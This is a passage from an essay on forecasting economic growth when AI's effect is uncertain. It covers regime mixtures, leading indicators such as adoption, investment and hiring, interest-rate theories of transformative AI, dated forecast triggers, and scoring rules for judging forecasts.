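Most of the difference comes from the least likely regime. The difference widens with the horizon because growth compounds. After 25 years, output is 1.64 times its starting level at the median, but the average across the three regimes is 2.2 times, equivalent to growth of 3.2 percent a year.

People who use forecasts need different numbers from this mixture:

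- A firm planning its capacity for a typical year needs the median, because growth will be 2 percent in four cases out of five.
- A budget office that wants the expected deficit needs the mean. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points, the difference between mean and median is worth almost $2 trillion over ten years, though nobody should trust that rule at 10 percent growth.
- Someone responsible for unemployment insurance or financial stability needs the 5 percent probability itself, which disappears from both the mean and the median.

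The best single forecast also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a point of under-forecasting does k times as much harm as a point of over-forecasting, the best forecast is the k/(1 + k) quantile of the growth distribution. With these probabilities, a forecaster should publish 3.5 percent only if under-forecasting is more than 4 times as harmful, and 10 percent only if it is more than 19 times as harmful. Governments usually lose more from over-forecasting, so a government that wants one number for its spending plans has good reason to use 2 percent.

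Mixtures are also slow to update. Suppose growth is 3.5 percent for a year and s is 3. The probability of the 3.5 percent regime rises only from 15 to 24 percent, and it takes four such years to reach 58 percent. The first strong year actually lowers the mean forecast from 2.6 to 2.4 percent, because it rules out growth of 10 percent. That update is correct only if the fast regime would have started by now. If it could start in 2030, a year of ordinary growth in 2027 is almost no evidence about it. Forecasters therefore need to give probabilities for when each regime might begin, not only for whether it will.

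The weakness of a mixture is that somebody has to choose the probabilities, and there is no track record for checking figures such as the 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress in Karger's survey.

### Indicators that move before GDP

Forecasters can adjust those probabilities before GDP shifts if other data move first.

**Adoption** has to come before any effect on productivity, and the share of British businesses that use AI doubled in about two years. But adoption surveys count a firm where one person drafts emails with AI the same way as one that has rebuilt its operations. Private companies hold most of the better data on how intensively people use AI, and Lee notes that firms log this use inconsistently. In Luck's comparison of industries, exposure to AI didn't predict productivity gains. There is no evidence yet on how much adoption it takes to produce a productivity boom.

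**Investment** has changed the most. US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 (IMF, 2026). KfW Research (2026), part of Germany's state development bank, puts the 2026 investment of five large technology companies at about 6.5 times its 2020 level. According to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), AI is expected to raise growth first through investment and later, more importantly, through productivity. Investment reflects what firms expect, and they can be wrong. This kind of investment was also strong in the late 1990s, before both a real productivity boom and a crash.

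**Prices** should fall for work that AI does cheaply, relative to prices for work it can't do. So far software prices have risen, although statisticians may be missing improvements in quality. The share of business output that goes to workers should also fall if machines replace them. It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it was already falling well before generative AI, so it is weak evidence by itself.

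**Hiring** may fall before layoffs begin, because not replacing people who leave is easier than dismissing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI was affecting entry-level workers most, especially those aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs. This is the most direct sign of an economic effect so far, but firms that hired too many people during the pandemic would also cut back on new recruits first. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs only partly separates the two explanations, because technology firms, which have many exposed jobs, were among those that over-hired.

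Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to forecast advanced AI. They rate capital investment and trends in computing power as highly robust, and forecasts of economic impact and predictions of specific dates as the least robust. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. Several imperfect indicators that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But changes in enthusiasm for AI could make investment, adoption and hiring rise or fall together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

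### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates are attractive as an indicator because investors lose money if they are wrong. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the argument starts from a standard equation:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that income now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Both expectations raise long-term real rates, so rates can indicate that investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect it to go well.

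In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or the market was badly wrong.

We can use the equation to calculate rates under the mixture. If impatience is 1 percent, θ is 1, and we ignore extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and a bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs 41 cents. If growth is certain to jump to 10 percent after ten years, the bond is worth 8 cents today. An investor who gives the jump a 5 percent chance would pay 39 cents, a yield of 3.14 percent. One who gives it a 50 percent chance would pay 24 cents, a yield of 4.7 percent.

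If the theory is right, low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely. But they are no evidence against investors seeing a 5 percent chance of it, because that would change the 30-year yield by only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from other movements in the bond market. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), for example, describe a long decline in real rates and a recent dispute over whether fiscal policy is raising or lowering them. Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about how AI affects interest rates.

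Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings new and better goods, a dollar may buy much more satisfaction later than it does now, and people might save more, not less. The theory also covers only some of the reasons people save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their future share of AI labour to depend on their wealth when AI arrives. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before any breakthrough, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. Actual rates are far lower, so either few investors hold such beliefs or the model leaves out something important.

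The best direct test found the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

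The fall in yields may not mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts. That is the simplest explanation, but it would be a strange response to good news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the fall as a puzzle, and The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions the simplest explanation. Investors might expect AI to improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer, or they might be buying bonds because they fear for their jobs and shares. The result is evidence that bond markets react to AI news, but if faster progress can push yields either up or down, a forecaster can't convert yields into a growth forecast.

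### Conditional forecasts with dated triggers

An institution unwilling to put a large AI effect in its baseline can publish what it would forecast if certain things happened, and commit in advance to a date for checking whether they have. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Either development would require revising assumptions that rely on slow progress.

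If "several weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, the horizon has to triple from its November 2026 level of up to 27 hours to meet the software trigger. That would happen around May 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or around October 2027 if it doubles every seven months. An institution that adopted this trigger today should therefore expect to use it within a year. It would also need to specify whether an AI that succeeds half the time, on tasks with clear instructions, counts.

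A trigger based on productivity is harder to set. Suppose a budget office will raise its estimate of trend growth if average growth over the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026 is at least two standard errors above the old 1.5 percent. With s at 3, the threshold is 3.0 percent, and growth in the last quarter of 2026 would have to be about 5.7 percent to reach it. With s at 1.6, the threshold is 2.3 percent, and the economy has almost certainly passed it. The office should choose s before the first figure for that quarter comes out on 4 February 2027. It should apply the rule to revised data, because the first release could be wrong by more than a point.

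Every trigger for raising a forecast needs a matching trigger for lowering it again. Stevanović's 1970s analogy lacked one. A budget office that raises its trend growth estimate in 2027 could commit to reversing the change if growth averages less than, say, 1.5 percent over the following three years.

Triggers should also match the decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should respond to AI capabilities, while policies for workers should respond to observed changes in the labour market. Tax forecasts should also respond to labour market changes, since a system that can do an accountant's job doesn't change income tax receipts until firms use it.

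### Models whose parameters can move

A model can also let its parameters change, as regime-switching models and models with drifting coefficients do. These models estimate the possible changes from past data, so for AI they would have the same problem as in 2021.

The task-based formula is more promising, because its inputs are things people can measure now. Korinek and colleagues' estimates for mid-2026 imply that AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks. With their middle value for the cost saving and a labour share of 60 percent, each extra percentage point of tasks adds about 0.27 percent to TFP. The forecast then depends on how fast the share of tasks grows:

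| Year to the middle of | TFP gain if the share grows 30% a year (points) | TFP gain if the share doubles every year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 2028 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 2029 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The first column is close to the allowances that CBO and the OBR already make. The second resembles a regime change, although both use the same equation and differ only in how fast one input moves. Measuring the share of tasks every year could show which path the economy was on by 2027 or 2028, long before productivity data would. The measurements would have to be much better than today's, because the 1.4 percent figure depends on a judgement about how much firms use AI.

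### When the break never comes

All of these adjustments make forecasts worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Forecasters made this kind of error in 2025. They had good reason to expect a break when the United States sharply raised tariffs that April, so they cut their growth forecasts, especially for the United States, but later raised them back to where they had been. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that world growth ended the year close to what forecasters had expected before the tariffs, so their original forecasts were better than the lowered ones.

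Forecasters could also learn the wrong lesson from one good or bad result. In the mixture of three regimes, a forecaster who publishes the mean of 2.6 percent will do worse 80 percent of the time than one who publishes the median of 2 percent. Which forecast is better on average depends on the score. The mean has the smaller expected squared error (3.1 compared with 3.5), while the median has the smaller expected absolute error (0.6 points compared with 1.0). An institution should therefore state, before the results come in, which score it is trying to minimise.

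Scoring probabilities avoids some of this, because forecasters get credit for the probability they gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a break a 20 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. If no break comes, they score 0.22 and 0.01, so the cautious correction makes the first forecaster's score slightly worse. If a break does come, they score 1.6 and 4.6. The first forecaster does better on average if breaks happen in more than about 7 percent of such cases.

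Forecasters can't tell from one country's productivity whether the true figure is above or below 7 percent, because a single result might take a decade. They can collect results faster by making the same kind of forecast for many industries, occupations and countries, and by scoring intermediate steps, such as capability and adoption, separately. They should also keep publishing the uncorrected forecast beside the corrected one. CBO and the OBR already state how much of their productivity forecast comes from AI, so anyone can subtract that amount and check later whether including it made the forecast better or worse.
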